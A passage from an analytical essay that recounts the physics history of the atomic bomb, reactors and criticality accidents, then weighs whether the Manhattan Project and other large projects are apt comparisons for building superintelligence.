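Frisch and Peierls also estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount of material in which *k* can reach 1. A large sphere has less surface for its volume than a small one, so a smaller share of its neutrons escape. The answer depends on the fission cross-section, which is the size of the target that a nucleus presents to a passing neutron. Frisch and Peierls assumed a value of 10<sup>−23</sup> square centimetres. On that assumption a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres, on average, before causing a fission. Their theory put the critical radius at 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. Taking the metal's density as 15 grams per cubic centimetre, they had

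critical mass = (4/3) × π × 2.1<sup>3</sup> × 15 ≈ 580 grams,

which they rounded to 600.

The correct figure is 46 kilograms, nearly 80 times as much. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, attributes the mistake to the value used for the cross-section, which was about eight times too large. Nobody had measured the cross-section because they had no pure uranium-235.

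Frisch and Peierls's wrong cross-section made a bomb look too easy to build. With the correct one and the metal's true density of about 19 grams per cubic centimetre, the same method would have given them a critical radius of nearly 14 centimetres and a mass of almost 200 kilograms. That mass is too high because they had also ignored scattering, in which neutrons bounce off nuclei and so take longer to escape. Including scattering lowers it to the true figure of 46 kilograms.

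The wrong cross-section may have helped greatly to get the bomb built. Uranium-235 is very hard to separate from uranium-238, so a wartime government was more likely to act on a plan that needed about a pound of uranium-235 than on one that needed a hundred pounds. Later estimates, which Mark Chadwick collects, varied widely.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
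| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD, a British government committee | 9 kg (most likely) to 43 kg (pessimistic) |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences | 2–100 kg |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| April 1943 | Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory | 60 kg |
| Today | Computer simulation | 46 kg |

The National Academy's committee couldn't say within a factor of 50 how much uranium a bomb would need. Yet it called the prediction that a bomb would work "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". James Chadwick of the MAUD committee put the chance of an explosive reaction at 99% if pure uranium-235 became available.

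This confidence was reasonable. If fast neutrons split uranium-235 and each fission releases clearly more than one neutron, a large enough piece of the pure metal must have a *k* above 1. Working out how large requires measuring the cross-sections. The physicists of 1941 had an explanatory theory of the bomb, but not yet the measurements to turn it into a good predictive law.

The theory was also no use to someone who didn't work through it. When Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German uranium project, heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, he at first refused to believe it was an atomic bomb. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), he couldn't imagine that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. At other times he had estimated that a bomb needed as little as ten kilograms. Later that month, in British captivity, he lectured the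 other German scientists, using a calculation much like the one Los Alamos had used in 1943.

Frisch and Peierls estimated the energy of the explosion more accurately. Their formula gave about 10 kilotons (10,000 tons of TNT), within a factor of about two of the yields of both wartime bombs, according to *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021). This was partly luck, since they expected that much energy from less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235, while the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

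### The Chicago reactor

The first human-made, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction took place on 2 December 1942 in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Fermi's team had stacked layers of graphite bricks, many containing lumps of uranium or uranium oxide. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which was acceptable in a reactor because it was not meant to explode.

The team could predict when the stack would become critical, meaning that *k* would reach 1. As the stack grew, they measured the neutron intensity at its centre and divided the square of its effective radius by that intensity. The result should fall to zero at the critical size, because the intensity would then keep rising without limit. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports a result of 25 after 51 layers and 9.5 after 54, a fall of about 5.2 per layer. At that rate it would reach zero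 just before layer 56. The team built 57 layers, and the reaction sustained itself.

The team's earlier predictions had been less accurate. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, the stack became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The team had worked out the quality of their materials from smaller test stacks and slightly underestimated it. As the stack neared critical size, they kept strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium in it so that it would not become critical unexpectedly. Any one strip was enough to stop the reaction.

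With all the strips out, *k* was about 1.0006. A generation of neutrons in such a reactor lasts about a thousandth of a second, so the 1,155 generations needed for the reaction to double should take little more than a second. At that rate, the reaction could have become millions of times as strong in half a minute.

Delayed neutrons prevented this. Most neutrons appear almost instantly when a nucleus splits, but about 0.65% come from the unstable fragments, some of them more than a minute later. Their average delay is about 13 seconds. Averaged over all the neutrons, this adds

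0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds

to each generation, so 1,155 generations take about 100 seconds. Fermi reported that the intensity doubled roughly every minute, which is close for such a simple calculation. With a control strip only one centimetre from the critical position, doubling took about four hours.

Delayed neutrons help control the reaction only while it depends on them. If *k* rises above about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons (those that appear at once) can sustain the reaction alone, and it grows much faster. A bomb explodes long before any delayed neutrons appear.

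### Two designs at Los Alamos

When Los Alamos opened in spring 1943, there was still a very small chance that no efficient bomb was possible. *Technical Review to August 1944*, part of the laboratory's official history, explains that nobody had measured how many neutrons uranium-235 released when fast neutrons split it. The neutrons might also have taken longer to emerge than physicists assumed. For plutonium, which reactors make from uranium-238, nobody had counted the neutrons at all.

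In July 1943 the Los Alamos laboratory measured how many neutrons plutonium releases per fission, using a speck almost too small to see. Plutonium released slightly more than uranium-235 did. By then the government had already decided to build a large plant to produce plutonium.

Los Alamos planned to use the gun method for both uranium and plutonium, firing one piece into another so that together they exceeded the critical mass. But in summer 1944, measurements of plutonium from a reactor revealed too much plutonium-240, a form that often splits by itself. The resulting neutrons would set off the reaction while the two pieces were still coming together, and the plutonium would blow itself apart with little force. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that this might happen, but the amount of plutonium-240 was a surprise, according to Physics Today's *A bet, Little Boy, and spontaneous fission*.

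The Department of Energy's history reports that the laboratory gave up on the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944. The laboratory turned to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. This pushes the nuclei closer together, so neutrons hit more of them before escaping. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter. Implosion is also much faster than a gun, which leaves less time for a stray neutron to spoil the explosion.

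This principle was simple, but squeezing the metal evenly was very hard. In early experiments, jets of material shot ahead of the rest. According to *Technical Review to August 1944*, researchers considered whether the jets were optical illusions. They needed new theory, machine calculations and much trial and error to solve the problem.

The bomb's designers weren't confident enough in the plutonium design to use it in war without testing it. The test, called Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Estimates of the energy it released have since ranged from about 18 to 21 kilotons, according to *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021).

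The uranium bomb kept the gun design. Researchers tested prototypes of the mechanism in late 1944, but they did not test it in a nuclear explosion before the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. This was partly because they had very little uranium-235 to spare, and partly because they understood the design well enough to expect it to work the first time. It did, which is strong evidence that they were engineering from known principles.

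### An explosion two and a half times too large

Nine years later, American designers greatly underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light nuclei. They tested it in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, they had predicted 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), and the bomb released 15. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives their best guess as 6 megatons and their expected range as 4 to 8, so the result was two and a half times the best guess and almost twice the top of the range.

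The designers misjudged how the lithium in the fuel would behave. About 40% of it was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers expected the remaining lithium, nearly all lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. But very fast neutrons can also break up lithium-7, which produces more tritium and frees another neutron. Fallout from the test spread over 7,000 square miles and exposed islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation.

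Castle Bravo's designers had a good explanatory theory of fission and fusion, but the bomb was more powerful than they predicted because they had left an important reaction out of their calculations. Their estimate of 4 to 8 megatons didn't allow for that kind of mistake. Still, they were trying to make an enormous bomb and had built every part of it for that purpose.

### Could a nuclear accident make a bomb?

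Nuclear chain reactions have started without anyone intending them, and the earliest known ones began before people existed. In 1972 a worker at a French nuclear fuel plant noticed that uranium from the Oklo mine in Gabon contained 0.717% uranium-235 instead of the usual 0.720%. Physicists first suspected that someone had used the uranium in a reactor, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. But the ore was natural, and it contained fission products because parts of the deposit had been nuclear reactors about two billion years earlier.

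In the 1950s the chemist Paul Kuroda worked out what a natural reactor would need, as Scientific American's *The Workings of an Ancient Nuclear Reactor* (2005) explains. The deposit had to be more than about two thirds of a metre across, so that neutrons wouldn't escape too easily. It also needed enough uranium-235, something to slow the neutrons down, and very little boron or other material that absorbs them. Uranium-235 decays about six times as fast as uranium-238, so it made up a larger share of natural uranium in the past, about 3% when the Oklo deposit formed. At Oklo, groundwater slowed the neutrons.

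The water also kept the reactors from running away. As the rock heated up, the water boiled off, the neutrons stopped slowing down, and *k* fell below 1. When the rock cooled, the water came back and the reaction started again. Researchers calculated from xenon trapped in the rock that one of the reactors ran for about 30 minutes at a time, with breaks of at least two and a half hours. This cycle continued for hundreds of thousands of years. The reactors' average power was probably less than 100 kilowatts.

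Oklo couldn't have exploded like a bomb even if the water had stayed. Uranium with less than about 5% uranium-235 can't sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons, however much of it there is. Oklo's uranium was 3% uranium-235, so its reaction needed slow neutrons, and Frisch and Peierls had shown that these are too slow for a bomb.

People have also started chain reactions by mistake, with much richer material. On 30 September 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured buckets of uranium solution into a tank that was the wrong shape for it. The uranium was about 19% uranium-235. The last bucket made the tank critical. The tank didn't explode, but the reaction continued on and off for about 20 hours, and two workers died of radiation sickness.

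At least 22 such accidents happened in processing plants between 1953 and 1999, and all but one involved liquids. When the reaction surges, the liquid heats up, expands and fills with bubbles, so more neutrons escape and *k* drops below 1. A first surge of 10<sup>17</sup> fissions could kill someone standing beside the tank, but it would release only about as much energy as an electric kettle uses in half an hour. A bomb that splits half a kilogram of uranium produces more than ten million times as many fissions.

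Solid metal is more dangerous in one respect, because it has no liquid to boil away. But the reaction can still be much faster than the movement that started it. Suppose one piece of metal falls towards another at 3 metres per second, and a stray neutron starts a chain when *k*, counting only prompt neutrons, has reached 1.01. The reaction then doubles every 70 generations, which take less than a millionth of a second. It could double 80 times while the piece moved less than a fifth of a millimetre. The metal would therefore heat up, expand and stop the reaction before *k* could rise much further.

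Uranium-235 produces far fewer stray neutrons than reactor-made plutonium does, so one might not arrive so early, and this protection is weaker for highly enriched uranium. But someone must first have separated a large amount of uranium-235 and made it into metal. Natural uranium has not contained even 3% uranium-235 for a very long time, and no known natural process produces the nearly pure metal. Plants that handle it also limit the size of each piece and keep the pieces apart.

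A power reactor can't turn into a bomb either. Its fuel typically contains less than 5% uranium-235, with other materials spread through it. When the reactor at Chernobyl surged out of control in 1986, it blew apart with a tiny fraction of a bomb's explosive energy. It still caused an enormous disaster by spreading radioactive material over a large area, which doesn't require a nuclear explosion.

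People have probably come closest to an accidental bomb with finished weapons. In 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up over Palomares, Spain. The ordinary explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact, scattering plutonium over the countryside. People had already separated the material, shaped it and surrounded it with explosives, but there was no nuclear explosion because the impact didn't set off the explosives evenly enough to squeeze the plutonium as designed.

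## Are the bomb and other large projects good comparisons for AI?

If AI resembles the atomic bomb, superintelligence will require a theory of intelligence and then a deliberate effort to apply it. The comparison is very popular, but most people who make it are thinking about other issues, such as funding, rivalry with China or arms control.

### Who makes the comparison

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies national priority. The Commission wrote that AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI, so it was in effect asking Congress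 to pay for superintelligence. The AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson quotes the proposal in *Laughable Madness* in order to attack it. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, linked the proposal to a bipartisan wish to outcompete China.

A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. His order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared its scale with that of the Apollo programme. But Scientific American noted that the order set no defined budget. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) says the aim is to double the productivity and impact of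 American research, which wouldn't require a superintelligence.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear history in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They warn that an American crash programme would provoke rivals, and they adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into a plan they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, summarises the plan as one in which each great power could attack the others' AI infrastructure, so none would dare to seek superintelligence alone. This can only deter people who know they are seeking superintelligence and whose rivals can see them doing so, so it would do little to stop a company from building it by accident.

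In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that officials and physicists ignored early warnings about the bomb until experiments convinced them, and he expects the American government to take up superintelligence in the same way. Ord is more cautious and treats the bomb's history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land".

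The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a narrower point, that somebody may see how to do something within hours of an expert calling it impossible. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, recalls that Szilard thought of the chain reaction the day after Rutherford's "moonshine" speech. But Szilard had only an idea. He didn't demonstrate the reaction he needed in uranium until March 1939, and the first bomb exploded nearly twelve years after the speech. Russell also picked a case in which the expert was wrong, whereas physicists who say that perpetual-motion machines are impossible have been right every time. An expert's "impossible" isn't proof, but we can't infer from one famous mistake how often such judgements fail.

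Someone who wants to use the bomb as evidence that superintelligence must be engineered needs more than a resemblance in urgency. The argument relies on four features of the bomb's history:

1. Physicists settled the basic science before anyone started building.
2. They could calculate what a bomb would require.
3. A sharp threshold separated failure from success.
4. One state-run project, with one purpose, did the work.

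### Did the theory have to come first?

Thórisson's main objection to the Commission is that the bomb rested on established physics, while AI has no proper theory of intelligence. He compares a Manhattan Project for AGI with one for alchemy in the 1100s. A reader commenting on *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, similarly likened the situation in AI to people discovering fission before Newton or Galileo.

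The physics was a little less settled than this suggests. Barak points out that when the American government approved the project, nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction, and physicists had only tiny amounts of uranium-235 and plutonium. Officials relied mainly on pen-and-paper calculations.

The bomb's designers had little choice but to start from theory, because nobody could build a weak bomb first and then improve it. A lump of uranium-235 with half the critical mass doesn't explode at all. Someone with no theory who tried lumps of one, two and three kilograms would have seen nothing to suggest trying fifty.

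Where the bomb's makers could get partial results, they relied much more on trial and error. A bad separation plant still produces slightly enriched uranium, so engineers could tell whether a change had helped. According to Ord, the Americans tried several methods in parallel, and realised only late in the war that they should run them in series, since each worked best at a different stage. They gave up on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier atoms move outwards. After the war, small teams got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes. The centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

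So the bomb probably needed a theory in advance because its builders got so little feedback before it worked. Language models are more like the separation plants, because developers can keep any change that lowers the error without knowing why it helped.

Thórisson could reply that the scores may measure the wrong thing. Alchemists learned to make cheap metals look more like gold, and a record of the colours would have shown steady progress towards gold, which they could never make by those methods. This objection is serious where a benchmark measures only something that resembles the ability people care about, but it is much weaker in mathematics, where a computer can check the proofs.

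### Could anyone calculate what was needed?

In a discussion of van Merwijk (2022), in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a commenter called sanxiyn reduces the uranium bomb to two unknown numbers, the critical mass and the rate at which a plant could separate uranium-235. With both numbers, anyone could calculate the wait:

time = uranium needed / uranium produced per day.

Ord reports that by the end of the war, American plants were producing enough enriched uranium for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months. That bomb held 64 kilograms, so the plants were making about a kilogram a day. If each bomb had needed 200 kilograms, producing enough for one would have taken more than six months.

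The physicists were much worse at estimating the cost. In 1941 Britain's MAUD committee thought that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants cost over 40 times as much, and the running costs per bomb were about 70 times the committee's figure. Niels Bohr had overestimated the effort in 1939, when he said that separating the uranium would mean turning the whole United States into one huge factory. Spending on the bomb peaked at about 0.4% of American GDP.

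An AI company can do the same kind of division. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes

10<sup>26</sup> / (10<sup>5</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. But nobody knows what number belongs on top if the aim is superintelligence. If the answer is 10<sup>32</sup>, the same chips would need almost 80,000 years.

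Barak considers predictability one of the main differences between AI and the bomb. Physicists could predict plutonium's potential for fission before anyone had made the element, whereas AI researchers can predict near-term scores on particular benchmarks but not much beyond that. He complains that people sometimes rely instead on opinion polls of scientists, which look quantitative but aren't based on any real analysis.

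This ignorance is as much a reason to worry about accidents as it is to think superintelligence is far away. Fermi's team knew roughly which layer of graphite would make their reactor critical, so they could slow down as they approached it. Builders who can't calculate where a threshold lies may cross it while they think they are still well short of it.

### Was there a line to cross?

A nuclear explosion is easy to recognize, even in a poor test, but AI has no such obvious finish. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, objects to comparisons with the bomb and the Moon landing because AI is "not a discrete project with a clear endpoint". A model can be far above the human level at programming and below it at remembering last week's meeting, so people will disagree about when to call it superintelligent.

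Yudkowsky thinks there may nevertheless be a hidden threshold. In his 2006 draft chapter, he compares self-improving AI with Fermi's reactor. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. Those lead to *k*<sup>2</sup> more, then *k*<sup>3</sup>, and if *k* is below 1 the total is

1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + *k*<sup>3</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − *k*).

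| *k* | Total improvements that start from one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.9994 | about 1,700 |
| 1.0006 | no limit |

Yudkowsky contrasts the last two values, which are almost the same. The physicists in Chicago added graphite at a steady pace, and someone watching only the bricks would have had no reason to expect anything special from the last few layers. Yudkowsky also warns against using the speed of human AI research to estimate how fast an AI would improve itself. It took physicists years to build the reactor, but the neutrons inside it multiplied at a rate that didn't depend on how fast the physicists worked.

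However, nobody has measured *k* for AI, and it isn't clear that there is anything to measure. Physicists can count neutrons because one is much like another, but a count of AI improvements would treat a trick that makes training 1% faster the same as the discovery of a new way of learning. Researchers also usually can't say which later discoveries an earlier one caused. In a reactor, *k* depends on materials that change little from minute to minute, whereas improvements to AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

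A reactor below the threshold multiplies neutrons from an outside source by 1/(1 − *k*). If human researchers are the source and AI multiplies their output in the same way, the formula gives a rough estimate of *k* for AI research. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. If AI caused all of that increase, then 1/(1 − *k*) = 1.9, and *k* is about 0.47. METR's confidence interval gives values of *k* between 0.33 and 0.64.

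The 0.47 figure isn't a measurement of *k*, because AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. But the formula suggests what a warning might look like. If *k* rose gradually towards 1, research would run five times as fast as people could manage alone, then ten times, then fifty, and researchers would notice. Fermi's team used this kind of rise to predict which layer would make their pile critical. There would be no such warning if a single discovery raised *k* from 0.5 to 1.5.

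Fermi's reactor was also easy to control because its chain reaction depended on neutrons that arrived late, so it grew slowly. Training runs that take months may slow AI research in a similar way. An AI that could improve itself substantially without waiting for a new training run would leave people much less time to react.

Yudkowsky's comparison explains well how steady work can have a sudden result. It isn't evidence that AI has such a threshold, because the same arithmetic would also describe a process in which *k* never reaches 1.

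### One project or many?

Five powers had atomic programmes during the Second World War, and only the American one produced a bomb. Ord shows how suddenly its spending grew, from about $15 million in the first three years of official support to $1.8 billion in the next three. In June 1944 the project employed over 125,000 people. Scientific work, which Ord calls "insight", accounted for only 8% of the cost. Most of the rest went on building and running plants, which he calls "grind".

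AI companies also spend far more on chips and electricity than on people who think of ideas, so we can infer little from a large budget about how much theory a project has. The rival bomb programmes failed partly because of mistakes that involved very little money. German physicists, for example, measured impure graphite, concluded that graphite wouldn't work in a reactor, and never corrected the error.

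In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) thinks the main difference between the bomb and AI is political economy. The Manhattan Project was a government programme for winning a war, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising, and now depends on stock markets and debt. Tooze cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock-market crash. The contrast isn't total, though. In a Financial Times column, he mentions an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, much of which went to private contractors who lobbied hard for the spending to continue.

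The army wanted a bomb and had no use for half of one, so it could not have built one by accident while trying to make something less powerful. An AI company wants a product that customers will pay for next quarter, and a more capable model nearly always helps with that. The company can therefore move towards superintelligence without anyone deciding to build it, although several companies have said that they want to.

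In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) believes that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She cites two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful, improvable tool to the public. If a model has a dangerous ability that its makers missed, millions of users may discover it, a risk that bomb designers did not face.

Gibbons does find one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. In both cases she worries about giving one person so much responsibility. This is an equally good argument for better oversight whether or not anyone understands the model.

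### Four other large projects

People who think large projects need known principles often mention others besides the bomb. Apollo and the Human Genome Project had a good theoretical basis and succeeded. Japan's Fifth Generation project and the European Union's Human Brain Project tried to reproduce parts of human thought or the brain itself without an adequate theory of either, and fell well short.

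| Project | Aim | Approximate cost | Known at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 1961–72 | Land people on the Moon and bring them back by 1970 | $26 billion | The laws of motion, and how to build smaller rockets | Six landings, the first in July 1969 |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Read the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA in 15 years | $2.7 billion | The structure of DNA, and a slow way of reading it | About 92% read, two years early |
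| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Computers that reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language | ¥50 billion ($400 million) | How to program with logical rules | Working machines, but no general reasoning and few buyers |
| Human Brain Project, 2013–23 | Simulate a whole human brain | €600 million | How single nerve cells carry signals, but not how a brain's are wired together | Brain atlases and research software, but no such simulation |

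When President Kennedy announced the Moon landing as a goal in May 1961, Americans had a total of fifteen minutes' experience of human spaceflight. But engineers could already calculate much of what the journey required. The speed a rocket gains is

exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without it).

Leaving Earth orbit for the Moon takes an extra 3.1 kilometres per second. If a rocket burns hydrogen fuel with an exhaust speed of about 4.1 kilometres per second, its mass before the burn must be *e*<sup>3.1/4.1</sup>, or about 2.1, times its mass afterwards. Engineers could therefore calculate, before the rocket existed, that slightly more than half of its mass in Earth orbit would have to be fuel.

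Apollo's engineers knew the principles of rocketry, but they still needed trial and error to make the engine work. The flame in the main engine of the Saturn V, the rocket that carried the astronauts, tended to oscillate violently enough to destroy the engine, and nobody could calculate how to prevent it. Engineers set off small explosive charges inside running engines to disturb the flame, and kept altering the plate that sprayed in the fuel until the flame settled down by itself. This took about 2,000 full-scale tests.

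The Human Genome Project was even easier to plan, because the researchers could measure their progress by counting letters of DNA. They expected to spend a dollar on each of the 3 billion letters. But reading the DNA didn't mean they understood it. Many biologists had expected to find around 100,000 genes, and there turned out to be only about 20,000 that code for proteins. Researchers still can't say what most of the sequence does, if it does anything. Similarly, someone who owns a trained neural network can read all the numbers in it without understanding what they do.

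Japan's trade ministry designed the Fifth Generation project around logical deduction. The researchers built computers with many processors that applied logical rules in parallel, and wrote new software for them. But ordinary computers soon became fast enough to compete, and deduction from hand-written rules couldn't cope with the vagueness of everyday knowledge. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

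Members of the Human Brain Project had trouble agreeing on what it was for. Its first leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. Nobody knew how much detail a useful simulation needed, or how to tell whether one was working. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's plans and management. New leaders took over, and the project moved towards building tools for other researchers.

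### How much can these cases show?

If we include the bomb, three projects with known principles succeeded and two without them fell short. If principles made no difference and the two failures landed at random among the five projects, they would land on exactly these two one time in ten, since there are ten ways to choose two projects from five. That would be weak evidence even from a random sample, but people chose these projects because they were famous and fitted the argument.

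Some large projects have fallen short of their goal despite known principles and heavy funding. By the late 1950s, physicists knew how hot and dense fusion fuel must be, and for how long, to release more energy than it takes to heat it. Governments then spent billions on fusion for decades without getting a commercial power station.

Penicillin is an exception of the opposite kind. In 1941 British doctors ran out of it while treating their first patient, who died. By June 1944 American companies had made more than two million doses, partly thanks to a better strain of mould from a rotting melon in Peoria, Illinois. The companies had an excellent working recipe, but biochemists didn't work out how penicillin kills bacteria until the 1950s and 1960s.

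The labels also depend on hindsight. In 1982, many supporters of Japan's Fifth Generation project would have said they had the principles, because they believed intelligence was largely logical deduction. They engineered their machines from that theory, and it proved inadequate. The people who trained large neural networks had much less of a theory and made much more progress. This weakens the case for using the Japanese project to show that AI needs principles, since working from a confidently held theory can be worse than having none.

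The Moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the atomic bomb all had targets that made success easy to recognise, which might explain their success just as well as theory does. It is much harder to tell whether a computer "reasons" or a simulation is "a brain". If clear targets matter more than theory, language models have better prospects than the Human Brain Project had, because developers can score them on thousands of tests, but their prospects are worse for abilities that nobody knows how to score.

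These cases show that an expensive project can fail for lack of theory, and that money doesn't reliably make up for that lack. They don't show that a lack of theory always causes failure, or how likely it is to do so for superintelligence.

### What carries over from the bomb

The bomb is probably most comparable to AI in the motives of the people involved, because those don't depend on the physics. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) uses Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to explain why scientists built something that frightened them. Some thought nobody could stop the discovery. Frisch and Peierls doubted that Britain should ever use such a weapon, but wanted one in case Germany had it. Others couldn't quite believe the worst would happen. Tallarita hears similar arguments from AI developers and concludes that people will very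 probably build superintelligence if it is feasible. If he is right, it doesn't need to arise by accident, because fear of the result won't be enough to stop people from trying to build it.

People in a race can also overestimate their rivals. The Manhattan Project's scientists feared a German bomb, but the German programme was never close to producing one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence in 1942 might have reduced the need for the project, and that AI experts could make the same mistake. Ord is surprised by how little the Allies spied on the German programme. AI companies that overestimate their rivals have a similar reason to hurry, which leaves them less time to understand what they have built.

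Barak points out that a new technology gets cheaper over time. The Manhattan Project was so expensive largely because its leaders were in a hurry and often paid for several approaches at once in case some failed. Other countries could later build bombs much more cheaply. Suppose the first superintelligence costs $64 billion and the price then halves every two years. After twelve years it costs $1 billion, which many more organisations can afford. Some of them will be less careful, and some may be trying to make something else. A smaller project might later stumble on a technology that only a giant, deliberate project can produce today.

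The critics whom Hatz reviews are right about many differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI has countless uses, much of the work is hard to detect, private companies do most of it, and experts disagree about the dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. That is fair, but most of the works in the review are about governing AI. A treaty based on counting chips might work even if nobody understood the technology, so its success wouldn't show whether building superintelligence requires a theory.

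Tooze's more general complaint is that historical comparisons tend to console people. They choose stories whose endings they can live with, and so underestimate how new their own situation may be. The bomb's history is consoling to anyone worried about accidents because of the order in which it happened. Physicists discovered fission, calculated what a bomb would need, persuaded a government to pay for it and tested the result on a date they had chosen. AI developers already have a recipe that keeps producing more capable models, and they find out what each model can do after training it. Someone who expects AI to follow the same order as the bomb will still be waiting for the discovery of its "fission" before worrying.
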